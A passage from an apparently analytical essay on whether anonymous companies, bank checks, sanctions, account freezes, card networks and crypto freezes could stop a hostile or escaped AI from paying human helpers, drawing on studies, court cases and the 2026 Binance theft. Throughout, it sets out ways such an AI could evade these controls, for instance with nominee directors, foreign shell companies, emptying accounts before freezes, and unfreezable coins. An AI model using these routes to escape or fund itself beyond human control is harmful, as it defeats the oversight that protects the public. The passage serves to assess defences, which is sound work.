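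Ten years later the team repeated the experiment with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds:

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer that required certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer that accepted uncertified identity documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
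| Offer that required no identity documents | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer had to approach about 11 providers to get an offer of an untraceable company in the first round, and about 10 in the second. The difference is too small to prove that things got worse, especially as the two lists of providers were different, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of new laws. In the first round, tax havens did much better than the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A customer had to try more than 25 providers in tax havens and only about 10 in the OECD. Most American providers ignored the emails, but over 40% of those that replied offered a company without asking for any identification.

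The experiment probably overstates how many anonymous companies a customer could get. An offer by email might not have led to a registered company, and some providers might have asked for a passport before they took the money. But sending ten emails takes an AI almost no effort, so it could keep asking until a provider agreed.

The company would then need a bank account. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley and colleagues set up twelve real companies with very different risk profiles and used them to ask 12,000 banks and other financial firms for corporate accounts. Banks' willingness to offer an account barely depended on the company's level of risk or its promised turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. Findley and colleagues attribute this to standard procedures that staff apply to every customer. Such procedures make it less likely that banks would notice something odd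 about an AI's company, but they might still require every company to provide its owner's passport.

Governments have tried to solve the problem with public registers of beneficial owners. Early registers accepted whatever companies told them. Findley and colleagues found that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began to require proof of identity from directors and owners in November 2025. The EU's highest court ended general public access to member states' registers in 2022. A 2024 EU law requires member states to verify the information in their registers and to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists.

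The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Congress passed a law in 2021 that would have made most companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country. A 2016 rule still requires banks to ask most corporate customers who owns and runs them. Investigators can get this information through the courts, but not for a company that has never had a bank account, such as one that holds only crypto.

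### Companies with no humans in them

Some lawyers think an AI could control a company directly. Bayern (2014) suggested that US law already permits this through the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can run it under almost any rules they agree on. A founder sets up an LLC, adopts an agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves. The company then has no members, but it can still own property and sign contracts.

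Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that they probably would, and that the objection hardly matters because there are other ways to get the same result. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Each company would have a member, as the law seems to require, but neither would have a human member. Or an LLC could keep its human members under an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to change anything. Only one US state would have to allow such companies, since other states normally accept the internal rules of a company's home state.

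LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also doubts that an LLC can exist without members, but accepts that the pair of companies would work. This worries him far more than it worries Bayern. He argues that a program can steal money without a company, but needs a legal identity to do ordinary business with people and build up wealth. He expects such companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program and it doesn't fear getting caught. He also thinks governments couldn't easily ban them, since companies can choose where to register and many governments depend on the fees.

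Bayern points out that a company run by software still has to obey the law and that a state can go to court to dissolve it. If someone sued the company, the program would have to be able to hire a lawyer, or the company could lose automatically. These constraints only help once somebody has noticed the company and has a reason to act against it.

The legal debate is of limited importance to a hostile AI that wants to pay workers. A company with no humans in it can't truthfully tell a bank which person runs it. LoPucki suggests that such a company could hire people to open its accounts, but an AI that had someone willing to do that could use an ordinary company instead. The AI could also hire a nominee as the company's director. Supplying nominee directors is a large and often legal business. LoPucki cites records that list two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. Someone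 with that many companies can't know much about any of them, and might sign papers for an AI without knowing it.

### Whether there is always a human to catch

Defenders of financial controls can argue that every one of these methods still needs a human somewhere, and that the authorities can find, frighten or recruit that person. There is good evidence that a human is still needed. Even with a government's resources, trained hackers and AI tools, North Korea still pays Americans to look after laptops. Arnold also expects sanctions evaders to keep needing intermediaries for at least the next few years. The exception is an account that an AI opens online with a forged document and a fake face. If that works, there is no helper to arrest, so this defence depends on banks catching most forgeries.

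Finding the helpers can take a long time. Chapman's laptop farm ran for three years, and the New Jersey scheme lasted about as long. One helper can also serve a large operation, as Chapman did with her 90 laptops. A hostile AI that needed five workers for two months might be finished before anyone opened an investigation.

Deterrence works best on people who know they are doing something wrong. Chapman's sentence of eight and a half years should deter anyone considering running a laptop farm. It is less likely to deter a nominee director with a lawful business, or someone who thinks they are handling payroll for a foreign start-up. Many people will also take the risk for very little, like the RentAHuman users who applied to supply verified financial accounts.

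Recruiting a helper as an informant may be the most useful option. A helper who works for an AI can't identify a boss for the police to arrest, and may know nothing beyond a few messages. But the helper's bank records show where the money came from and who received it. Investigators could leave the account open for a while and use it to find the other workers.

Arnold's prediction that AI networks will survive arrests is only partly right, because an AI can easily copy software agents but not verified bank accounts. If the police arrest a helper and the bank freezes the helper's account, the AI has to find another person, gain their trust and get them through the identity checks.

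The more helpers an AI pays, the more likely it is that at least one will be exposed. If each helper independently had a 5% chance of exposure in a given year, an AI with 50 helpers would have about a 92% chance of losing at least one that year. The others might be safe if they had never heard of each other and had no payments in common. But it is hard to keep a large workforce separated in this way when all its money comes from one source, and a single exposed account could lead investigators to many more.

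## Account freezes, card networks and sanctions against an AI

Once investigators have found an account, the bank can usually suspend it if it looks suspicious, because its contract with the customer allows this. Police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize the money. Governments can go further and freeze everything a sanctioned person or company has, often without asking a judge first.

### From a name to a frozen account

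The main American power to do this comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the president to first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but must make a new declaration for a new kind of threat.

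The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions day to day, mostly under emergencies that presidents declared years ago. One covers cyberattacks, and OFAC's rules for it let the Treasury Secretary sanction anyone responsible for hacking that seriously threatens the United States, for example by disrupting essential services or stealing a great deal of money. The Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of State but doesn't need a court's approval. If the target sues, judges ask whether the decision was arbitrary and whether substantial evidence supports it, and officials can show them classified evidence that the target never sees. OFAC can also freeze property while still investigating.

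OFAC then publishes the name, sometimes with crypto wallet addresses, and every bank has to look for it. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes the process. Software compares the list with the bank's customers and with the people named in each payment. Banks should check a wire transfer before they send it, and a new customer before the account opens or soon afterwards. A bank that considers its customers low-risk might check existing ones weekly, monthly or even quarterly. When the bank finds a match, it moves the money into a separate account that earns interest, and it has ten business days to tell OFAC. According to *OFAC FAQ 9*, the listed person still owns the money but can't use it.

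Sanctions cannot reach wages or other money sent before the listing. Any later transfer is legally void, so a worker who received one has no right to keep the money, though nobody is likely to try to recover $25 from a worker.

A customer who acts quickly can move money between the publication of OFAC's list and the bank's next check. An AI could read the list as soon as it came out, or notice its first failed payment within seconds, and empty whichever accounts were still open. Investigators can prevent this by freezing every account they know about at once, but that means leaving the accounts open until they have found most of them, and the AI can go on paying people in the meantime.

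The software's bigger weakness is that it misses borrowed names, such as the one Do Phi Khanh probably lent to Kim Se Un. OFAC partly addresses this for companies by requiring banks to block the property of any company at least half owned by listed persons, even if the company itself isn't on the list. But an AI that controls a company through a nominee doesn't own any of it, so OFAC would have to find and list each company separately. Some banks check a company's directors and beneficial owners against the list, while others check only the company. For ordinary electronic payments within the United States, which include most payrolls, the sender's bank checks the sender, the worker's bank checks the worker, and each relies on the other's check.

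### Card networks and the dollar

Card networks can refuse someone without an emergency or a sanctions list. To take cards, a seller needs a contract with an acquirer, the bank or payment firm that collects card payments on the seller's behalf. The acquirer has to follow the rules of Visa or Mastercard. The acquirer or the card network can end the arrangement within days, without having to prove anything to a judge.

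This gives them more control over sellers than over employers. Cards carry money from many buyers to a few sellers, whereas wages go from one payer to many workers. On RentAHuman, an agent's card payment goes to the marketplace, which then pays the worker by other means. The bank that issued the card can cancel it, and under OFAC's rules a US bank must stop honouring a listed person's cards. Visa and Mastercard could cut off the whole marketplace, but that would also stop every honest customer from paying.

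American control over dollar payments reaches much further. Suppose a company in Dubai wants to pay a contractor in Manila in dollars. Their banks may have no dealings with each other, but each probably has a dollar account at a large New York bank, known as its correspondent bank, which moves the money from one account to the other. American law applies because an American bank briefly holds the money, even though neither the company nor the contractor has any connection to the United States. If either is on the sanctions list, the FFIEC manual requires the New York bank to keep the money in a blocked account rather than send it back.

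The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". In their 2019 article of that name, they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where others already connect. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Most governments have no hub of their own, but the United States has this power over dollar payments, and the EU has some of it over SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most international payment messages between banks.

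Monitoring payments may be more useful against a hidden AI than trying to block them, because a New York bank can't block a name it doesn't recognise but still keeps a record of the payment.

Some ways around the New York banks are quite ordinary. An AI with five workers in Manila could send a year's wages to a local company in one transfer and then pay the workers in pesos, so only the first payment would involve a US bank. The US Treasury also lists "nested" accounts as a weakness. A small foreign bank sends its payments through a larger foreign bank's account in New York, and the American bank may know very little about the small bank's customers. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* explains that a bank which only passes on a payment is responsible if information it already had gave it reason to know that a blocked party was involved, but the bank doesn't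 have to investigate every party it doesn't know.

Other governments could close some of these routes by freezing accounts too, but few enforce freezes well. The Treasury cites a FATF finding that fewer than 20% of jurisdictions effectively enforced controls on financing for weapons of mass destruction, and that nearly half lacked an adequate law.

### Whether an AI can be a target in law

US sanctions law was written for people, companies and foreign states. It has four requirements that matter here:

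| Requirement | What the law covers | How an AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An individual, or an entity such as a company, group or other organisation | Unclear |
| A foreign threat | A threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States | Missing if the AI was built in the country and acts only there |
| A foreign interest | Property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, direct or indirect | Missing if only Americans, or nobody, have a claim to the money |
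| Property | Things that somebody can own | Money qualifies, but software that nobody controls does not |

OFAC might argue that thousands of copies of an AI working together are a "group" or "other organization". But a judge could easily disagree, because the other examples in OFAC's definition are partnerships, associations, trusts, joint ventures and corporations, which are all arrangements among people.

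The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a crypto mixer made of smart contracts. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, receives a secret password, and later withdraws the same amount to a different wallet. If thousands of people do this, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or remove at least 20 of the contracts, so nobody could switch those contracts off anymore.

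OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen crypto. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023) the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sided with the government. The court accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity and that the smart contracts were its property. It compared them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin.

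An appeals court reversed this in November 2024. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could own contracts that nobody could alter, remove or keep others from using. A vending machine, by contrast, has an owner who can unplug it. He added that the listing hadn't stopped the software, and that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The government had relied on OFAC's broad definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that the software was neither, because a contract needs two parties and a service needs human effort.

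The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court. It wanted the case dropped as moot, but the users asked for a judgment to stop the Treasury from listing Tornado Cash again. The judge granted one in April, permanently barring the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, as Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* reported. But one developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, as DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* noted.

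The ruling is narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the organisations behind many similar services keep some control over the software, and the court's reasoning would not protect those. Willett also declined to decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the contracts. That leaves open whether something that is mostly software can be a "person" on the list, which is the most important question for an AI.

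His method still suggests that the government could have trouble in court. Judges defer to OFAC about facts, such as who hacked whom, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they have interpreted the law for themselves. Officials could have overwhelming evidence that an AI was hostile and still lose because a 1977 law doesn't mention AI. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the law.

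Because IEEPA requires a foreign link, it might not apply at all to an AI that a Californian company built and that runs on American servers and pays Americans from American accounts, however dangerous the AI is. But any foreign connection helps the government, because the law covers "any interest" a foreign national has in the property. Using a shell company in Hong Kong or a nominee in Laos would therefore make the AI easier to sanction, though harder to find.

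OFAC could also sanction the AI's helpers instead of the AI. The cyber rules apply to anyone who materially supports the hacking itself, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether the AI counts as a person. The hacking would still have to come from abroad, at least in substantial part. An AI built in California would already be foreign to every government except the American one.

Sanctions might not reach money that has no legal owner. The Tornado Cash ruling was about software, whereas coins are clearly things that people can own, and most of a hostile AI's money would have a human owner. Stolen crypto still belongs to the victim, and fees that an AI diverts from its employer belong to the employer. But an escaped AI might earn crypto for itself and keep it in a wallet to which only it has the keys. If an AI can't own anything, perhaps nobody has an interest in those coins, and then there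 is no foreign interest to block. OFAC also can't list a smart contract that keeps paying workers after its creator has shut down if nobody can change the contract, at least in the three southern states where the appeals court's rulings bind other federal courts.

Civil forfeiture, an older procedure, deals with this quite well. The government sues the property and not its owner, which is why such cases have names like *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*, a 2020 case about crypto stolen by North Korean hackers. The government has to show that the money more likely than not came from a crime or was involved in one. It doesn't need a conviction, a foreign link or a known owner. Anyone who wants the money back must claim it in court. An AI can't do that, and a nominee who tried would have to explain where the money came from. If nobody claims it, the government normally wins by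 default.

Forfeiture requires a crime, so money that an AI earned by writing legitimate software can't be forfeited until the AI spends it on something illegal. Even then, many crimes require intent. Krook points out that courts recognise no intent in an AI, which could make a crime hard to prove if no human knew what was going on. A government that wins a forfeiture case still can't collect the coins unless someone has the keys or an exchange or token issuer cooperates.

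### Penalties for everyone else

A government that can't reach an AI can still punish the people and firms that deal with it. OFAC's rules forbid Americans to pay a listed party, accept money from it, work for it or use its services. The law set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government has since raised the $250,000 figure for inflation. People who break the rules wilfully can get up to 20 years in prison.

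Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, explain that OFAC can impose civil penalties on someone who had no idea that the other party was on the sanctions list. In theory, an American who ran a $25 errand for a listed AI could face a penalty 10,000 times the fee. In practice, OFAC considers the circumstances and would have little reason to pursue someone who couldn't have known. The threat of a penalty mainly deters people who do know, and firms with a lot to lose.

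Banks have an especially strong incentive to refuse payments, because they risk a fine if they let a forbidden one through, while IEEPA protects them from being sued if they block an innocent one in good faith. This helps explain the overblocking that the Iranian lawyer met on RentAHuman. Overblocking could be useful against an AI. Banks and marketplaces could turn away every software customer that can't show which person or company it acts for, without waiting for OFAC to identify the hostile one. This would also block honest users, and it wouldn't stop an AI that used a human's account in the ordinary way.

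Clients would also have to stop buying from a listed AI, which would cut its income as well as its payroll. Employers already face this problem with North Korean IT workers, and it may get worse. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, President Trump ordered US agencies in March 2026 to act more aggressively against international cybercrime groups. The firm considers cyber sanctions a powerful tool against schemes that use AI, but warns that they also put US companies at greater risk.

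When an AI agent makes a forbidden payment, Enzer and colleagues expect officials to ask who funded the wallet, who set the agent's limits, who could have stopped the payment and who gained from it. Officials would look first at the company that deployed the agent, then at wallet companies and stablecoin issuers if they could have blocked the payment. The makers of software that nobody controls would be the least exposed.

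Strict liability gives a company good reason to supervise its own AI agent, and this supervision might catch a secretly hostile AI that starts paying strangers. An escaped AI has no company responsible for it, so the pressure falls on whoever still provides it with services, such as wallet firms and server hosts. Strict liability gives them a reason to check more carefully, but no guidance on what to look for.

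US sanctions can also reach some foreigners. A non-American can break them by causing an American to break them, for instance by sending a disguised payment through a bank in New York. The United States also uses secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for dealing with a listed party even when no American is involved. A small money changer might not care, but a large bank could be ruined by losing its dollar accounts.

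The president also can't use IEEPA to stop personal messages that carry nothing of value, or the import and export of information such as publications, films and artworks. A listed AI could therefore still talk to people. It might also be able to reward them legally with something it had written, although a trading strategy written for one helper may not qualify.

### WikiLeaks

In late 2010 the website WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic messages. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America soon stopped handling its money, although no court had ruled that it had broken the law. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beyond blockade*, US officials had pressed American companies to cut it off.

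WikiLeaks said that the cut-off reduced its donations by 95%, even with some workarounds. DataCell, the Icelandic company that collected the donations, had been processing about €70,000 a day just before the cut-off, according to a Reuters report on VINnews. WikiLeaks's cash reserves fell from $992,000 in December 2010 to less than $124,000 in June 2012, according to The Verge Today, and in 2011 it suspended publishing for lack of money.

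WikiLeaks survived a 95% cut in its income, which is about as much as a financial blockade can achieve. Its income of €70,000 a day was surely a peak, but 5% of that would be €3,500 a day, or over €100,000 a month. Its reserves lasted at least 18 months. A hostile AI that had saved $992,000 before anyone noticed could pay five people $4,000 a month each for about four years without any income.

Blocking payments to WikiLeaks depended heavily on knowing who the money was for. In July 2011 DataCell got card payments working again through Valitor, the Icelandic partner of Visa and Mastercard, without telling Valitor that the money would go to WikiLeaks. International Business Times' *WikiLeaks loses Icelandic financial lifeline* reported that Valitor closed the route within days, after it found out. WikiLeaks could hardly stay hidden, because it was famous and had to advertise for donations,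 but an AI that pays wages doesn't need to make its identity public.

The courts took well over two years to undo what the companies had done in days. The Register (2012) reported that in July 2012 an Icelandic court gave Valitor 14 days to resume payments or be fined 800,000 krónur (about $6,200) a day. Valitor appealed and lost in the country's Supreme Court in April 2013.

### Canada's frozen accounts

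Canada used account freezes against its own citizens in early 2022, when truckers and their supporters occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked border crossings in protest against COVID-19 rules. The government declared a public order emergency on February 14. The next day it ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved and report those holdings to the police or the intelligence service.

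The police passed details of about 57 people and organisations to financial institutions, which froze about 257 accounts, or between four and five for each name, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*. No judge had to approve the names. This all happened in nine days, because the government revoked the order on February 23.

The numbers show how quickly banks can act once they have a name, but not whether the freezes ended the protest. Police cleared Ottawa's streets in the same week, and some of the border blockades had already ended. The police also had an advantage they would lack against a hidden AI, because the protesters were standing in public next to their trucks.

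The courts later ruled that the government had gone too far. JURIST's *Federal Court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024) reported that the judge, Richard Mosley, treated freezing an account as a "seizure", which must be reasonable under Canada's Charter of Rights. The police had needed only a "bare belief" that the order covered someone, which he found insufficient. He also ruled that the protests didn't meet the law's definition of a threat to national security, which requires serious violence. An appeals court agreed in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

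An AI attack that killed people would meet the requirement of serious violence, but an AI that was quietly hiring would not. The standard of proof would be even harder to meet. If a hostile AI's accounts look like those of thousands of small businesses, the police may have only a bare belief about which ones are the AI's, and freezing accounts on that basis would stop many innocent people from paying their rent. A stricter standard protects them but gives the AI more time. In Canada the judgments came about two and four years after the freezes, too late to have helped an AI pay its workers, but they might make the next government and its lawyers slower to act.

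### Russia's cards

Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their existing Visa and Mastercard cards inside the country.

Russian-issued Visa and Mastercard cards still worked in Russian shops after the two American networks left, because the networks no longer carried those payments. In 2014 they had cut off several Russian banks under US sanctions over Crimea, and Russia responded by building its own payment system. From 2015 a company owned by Russia's central bank processed all card payments within the country, whatever logo was on the card. The same company launched a Russian card called Mir.

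The United States then put pressure on the new system, Mir. In September 2022 several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir cards after the US Treasury warned that new agreements with its operator could expose them to sanctions. In February 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the operator itself, along with other parts of Russia's financial system. By then the United States had sanctioned more than 4,000 people and organisations over Russia in two years. The pressure made Mir far less useful abroad, but Russians could still pay each other at home.

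Russia's cards kept working because the Russian state wanted them to. The company that kept them going could refuse a payment just as Visa could, though it would have the same trouble identifying which payments to refuse. China, India and Brazil also have systems that don't need Visa or Mastercard. A hostile AI would gain from paying its workers through such a system only if the government behind it was on the AI's side, or was less willing or able to look for the AI than the government whose system it had left.

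## Which cryptocurrencies can be frozen, and what North Korea's thefts show

Banks, card networks and Russia's state payment company all employ people who can refuse a payment, but much of crypto has nobody who can. Marino and Juels warn of three dangers that follow from this difference.

Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that an AI can go on paying people after the authorities have discovered it. "Anonymity" means that investigators may not realise an AI is behind an address. "Automaticity" means that a smart contract guarantees payment. They think this guarantee would be especially useful in recruiting for illegal work, since criminals tend not to trust each other and can't sue a client who cheats them.

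Marino and Juels concede quite a few exceptions. Exchanges check identities, issuers can block stablecoins, the public ledger sometimes reveals who its users are, some smart contracts have an emergency exit, and Ethereum's users have reversed a theft at least once. Marino and Juels accept that each exception reduces the danger, and several of the safeguards they propose depend on these exceptions. Whether crypto would let a hostile AI bypass the banks therefore depends on how much money the exceptions cover.

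Payments that nobody can reverse are also a risk for the AI, because there is no bank that could try to get the money back after a mistake or a theft. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that accidentally sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000 in ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

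### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. When one user pays another, the contract first checks a list of blocked addresses. If the payer is on it, the payment fails. Otherwise, the contract lowers the payer's balance and raises the recipient's. Only someone with the issuer's keys can change the list of blocked addresses.

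To freeze a wallet, the issuer needs its address, which usually comes from the victim, a tracing company or the police. If staff decide to act, they sign an instruction and send it to the blockchain like any other transaction. Once the network has processed it, which normally takes seconds or minutes, any attempt to send tokens from that address fails. The user still has the keys and can see the balance. If the issuer offers its token on several blockchains, it has to repeat the instruction on each one.

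The two largest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, freeze funds in slightly different ways. Circle's contract rejects payments both to and from a blocked address. Tether's original contract on Ethereum rejects only payments from it, so a blocked wallet can still receive tokens. Tether can also destroy the tokens in a blocked wallet and issue new ones to the rightful owner.

An issuer can even freeze tokens inside a smart contract that nobody controls. When the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle blocked about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. This weakens the guarantee that Marino and Juels worry about. If an AI locked its workers' USDC wages in an unstoppable contract, Circle could block the contract's address, and the payments would fail even though the contract still ran.

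Workers could also lose wages they had already received. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some wallets that issuers blocked after a recent theft did not belong to the hackers, and warns that anyone who receives tainted tokens could have their wallets blocked too. An ordinary bank freeze rarely extends to people who later receive the money. If workers knew about the risk, some would refuse to work for a stranger who paid in stablecoins, though others might ask for bitcoin instead.

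### Coins that have no issuer

Bitcoin has no list of blocked addresses and no issuer that could maintain one. Every computer in the network accepts a payment as valid if the right key has signed it and the payer hasn't already spent the coins. Companies and individuals called miners add valid payments to the ledger in batches called blocks. A miner can leave a payment out, as the large mining group F2Pool did in 2023 with a few payments from sanctioned addresses, but another miner will usually include it to earn the fee. To keep it out permanently, miners with most of the network's computing power would have to reject every block that contained it. Ether has no issuer either, and blocking it would take similar cooperation among the many operators who run Ethereum.

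A blockchain's users can also agree to change its rules. In 2016 a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, so Ethereum's developers had time to write new software that moved it into a refund contract. Most of the network adopted the change, and those who objected continued with the old version as a separate currency. Ethereum's users did not change the rules again when North Korea stole $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They might be more willing if an AI threatened everyone's lives. But they would have to agree on which coins belonged to the AI, and it could spend them in the meantime.

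A coin can sometimes be stopped even if it has no issuer who can block an address. This is easier when few people run the network, because fewer have to agree. BNB, the currency of a blockchain launched by the exchange Binance, has no such issuer. In 2022 a hacker created 2 million BNB, worth around $570 million, and the operators halted the whole network. The hacker still got away with around $115 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Matthews (2026) in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*.

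Some networks have an emergency council that can freeze funds. One is Arbitrum, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records the results on Ethereum. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token elect a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change the network's software in an emergency without a public vote. The council did this on October 30, 2026, the day after thieves robbed Binance. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), the council temporarily changed the contract that passes instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that Arbitrum would accept transfers from the thieves' address without their signature. It then moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB out of their reach.

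At prices a few days later, those coins were worth about $31 million, or half a percent of what the thieves had taken. More importantly, the episode showed that nine people could take away the ether the thieves held on Arbitrum, even though nobody could freeze what they held on Ethereum.

### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest crypto exchange. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from its wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Binance's early investigation suggested that the hackers got in through a software engineer's laptop and then approved the withdrawals themselves. TRM Labs and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. North Korea denies involvement.

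Tether, the issuer of USDT, blocked 971.1 million of the tokens 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and Circle, the issuer of USDC, blocked 823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, reports that the total frozen passed $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm.

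Estimates of the amount stolen differ slightly, partly because crypto prices kept moving. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) explains that the coins TRM Labs valued at $6.36 billion when they left Binance were worth $6.23 billion by the time it reported. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) includes the figures Binance gave the same week, and Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) includes those of Elliptic, another tracing company. The most recent official figures are in the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

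| Who counted | Date | Taken | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | October 30 | $6.36 billion | Nearly $2.7 billion |
| Binance | October 30 | About $6.3 billion | About $3 billion |
| Elliptic | November 3 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion |
| US Justice Department | November 23 | Over $6 billion | Over $2.9 billion, including money seized or returned |

The share blocked is therefore between 42% and 48%. Some of the variation is probably rounding, and some reflects later freezes. Circle froze $823 million and Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*. With the Arbitrum coins, that makes only about $2.35 billion. But the Justice Department is now trying to recover over $1.1 billion in USDC, according to Casiano (2026), in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*. Circle must therefore have blocked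 roughly $300 million more after the first night, which would account for most of the difference.

The issuers froze the stolen money within hours, and the courts spent the following weeks deciding who should get it. On November 12, the Justice Department (2026) announced "the court-authorized seizure and restraint of more than $1.2 billion" stolen from Binance. An official added that his division had helped to halt "about half" of the theft, which slightly overstates its role. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that the $1.2 billion was part of the $2.7 billion that crypto companies had already frozen. Eleven days later, the department filed to forfeit over $1.1 billion of the same assets so that it could return them to Binance. These sums overlap, so they should not be added together.

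The exceptions that Marino and Juels concede, mainly the one for stablecoins, thus covered nearly half of the money, but most of the rest was as hard to freeze as they warn. The thieves held about $2.4 billion in more than 18,000 bitcoin and 420,000 ether, which no issuer could block. Over $1.2 billion more was neither frozen nor part of these main holdings. It may have been in other tokens, some of which the thieves had perhaps already exchanged.

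The thieves' large loss in stablecoins is surprising, because they had 37 minutes and software could have begun exchanging the tokens for ether within seconds. The obstacle was probably the size of the haul. Automated exchanges hold limited reserves of each coin, so anyone who tries to sell a billion dollars' worth at once gets a terrible price. A hostile AI that needed only enough for a few salaries wouldn't have this problem.

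### Where the unfrozen money went

The launderers started slowly. By November 7 they had converted about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). They had not moved the bitcoin they stole directly, or most of the ether. On November 22, $2.35 billion was still in wallets that Elliptic linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

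Much of what did move went through THORChain, an exchange with no company in charge. Independent operators run its computers and jointly control pools of coins on several blockchains. A user, who doesn't have to give a name, sends ether to one pool, and the network pays out bitcoin of the same value, minus a fee, from another. By November 27, over $600 million of the stolen crypto had passed through THORChain, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), though some of the money may have passed through, and been counted, more than once.

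The FBI had tried to prevent this by publishing the thieves' addresses on October 31 and urging crypto services, including THORChain, to block them, but THORChain's operators didn't. Chad Barraford, a THORChain co-founder, later argued that 98% of its trading was for people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty" and that criminals would find another exchange if THORChain closed. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the launderers.

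THORChain's operators could have stopped the trades. In February 2025, while the ether stolen from Bybit was passing through, a few of them voted to halt trading in ether, but others quickly reversed the decision. Most operators don't want to use this power, though governments could pressure them individually. In 2025 German police seized the servers of eXch, another exchange that had swapped some of the stolen ether and asked for no identification. Acting against eXch was easier because it had servers in Germany and a small team.

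A $1 million fee on $600 million is less than 0.2%, while the American helpers in one North Korean IT worker scheme kept about 14% of the revenue. Swapping one cryptocurrency for another is cheap when no human has to let others use their identity or take a risk, but the launderers will need human brokers to turn the bitcoin into cash.

The launderers also used coinjoins to make the bitcoin harder to trace. If ten people each put one bitcoin into a single transaction and each takes one out at a new address, the ledger shows ten coins going in and ten coming out, but not who received which. Elliptic had traced $149 million of the stolen money into coinjoins by November 22 and $342 million by November 27. Some of this may be bitcoin that the launderers had bought on THORChain, so adding it to the $600 million could count the same money twice.

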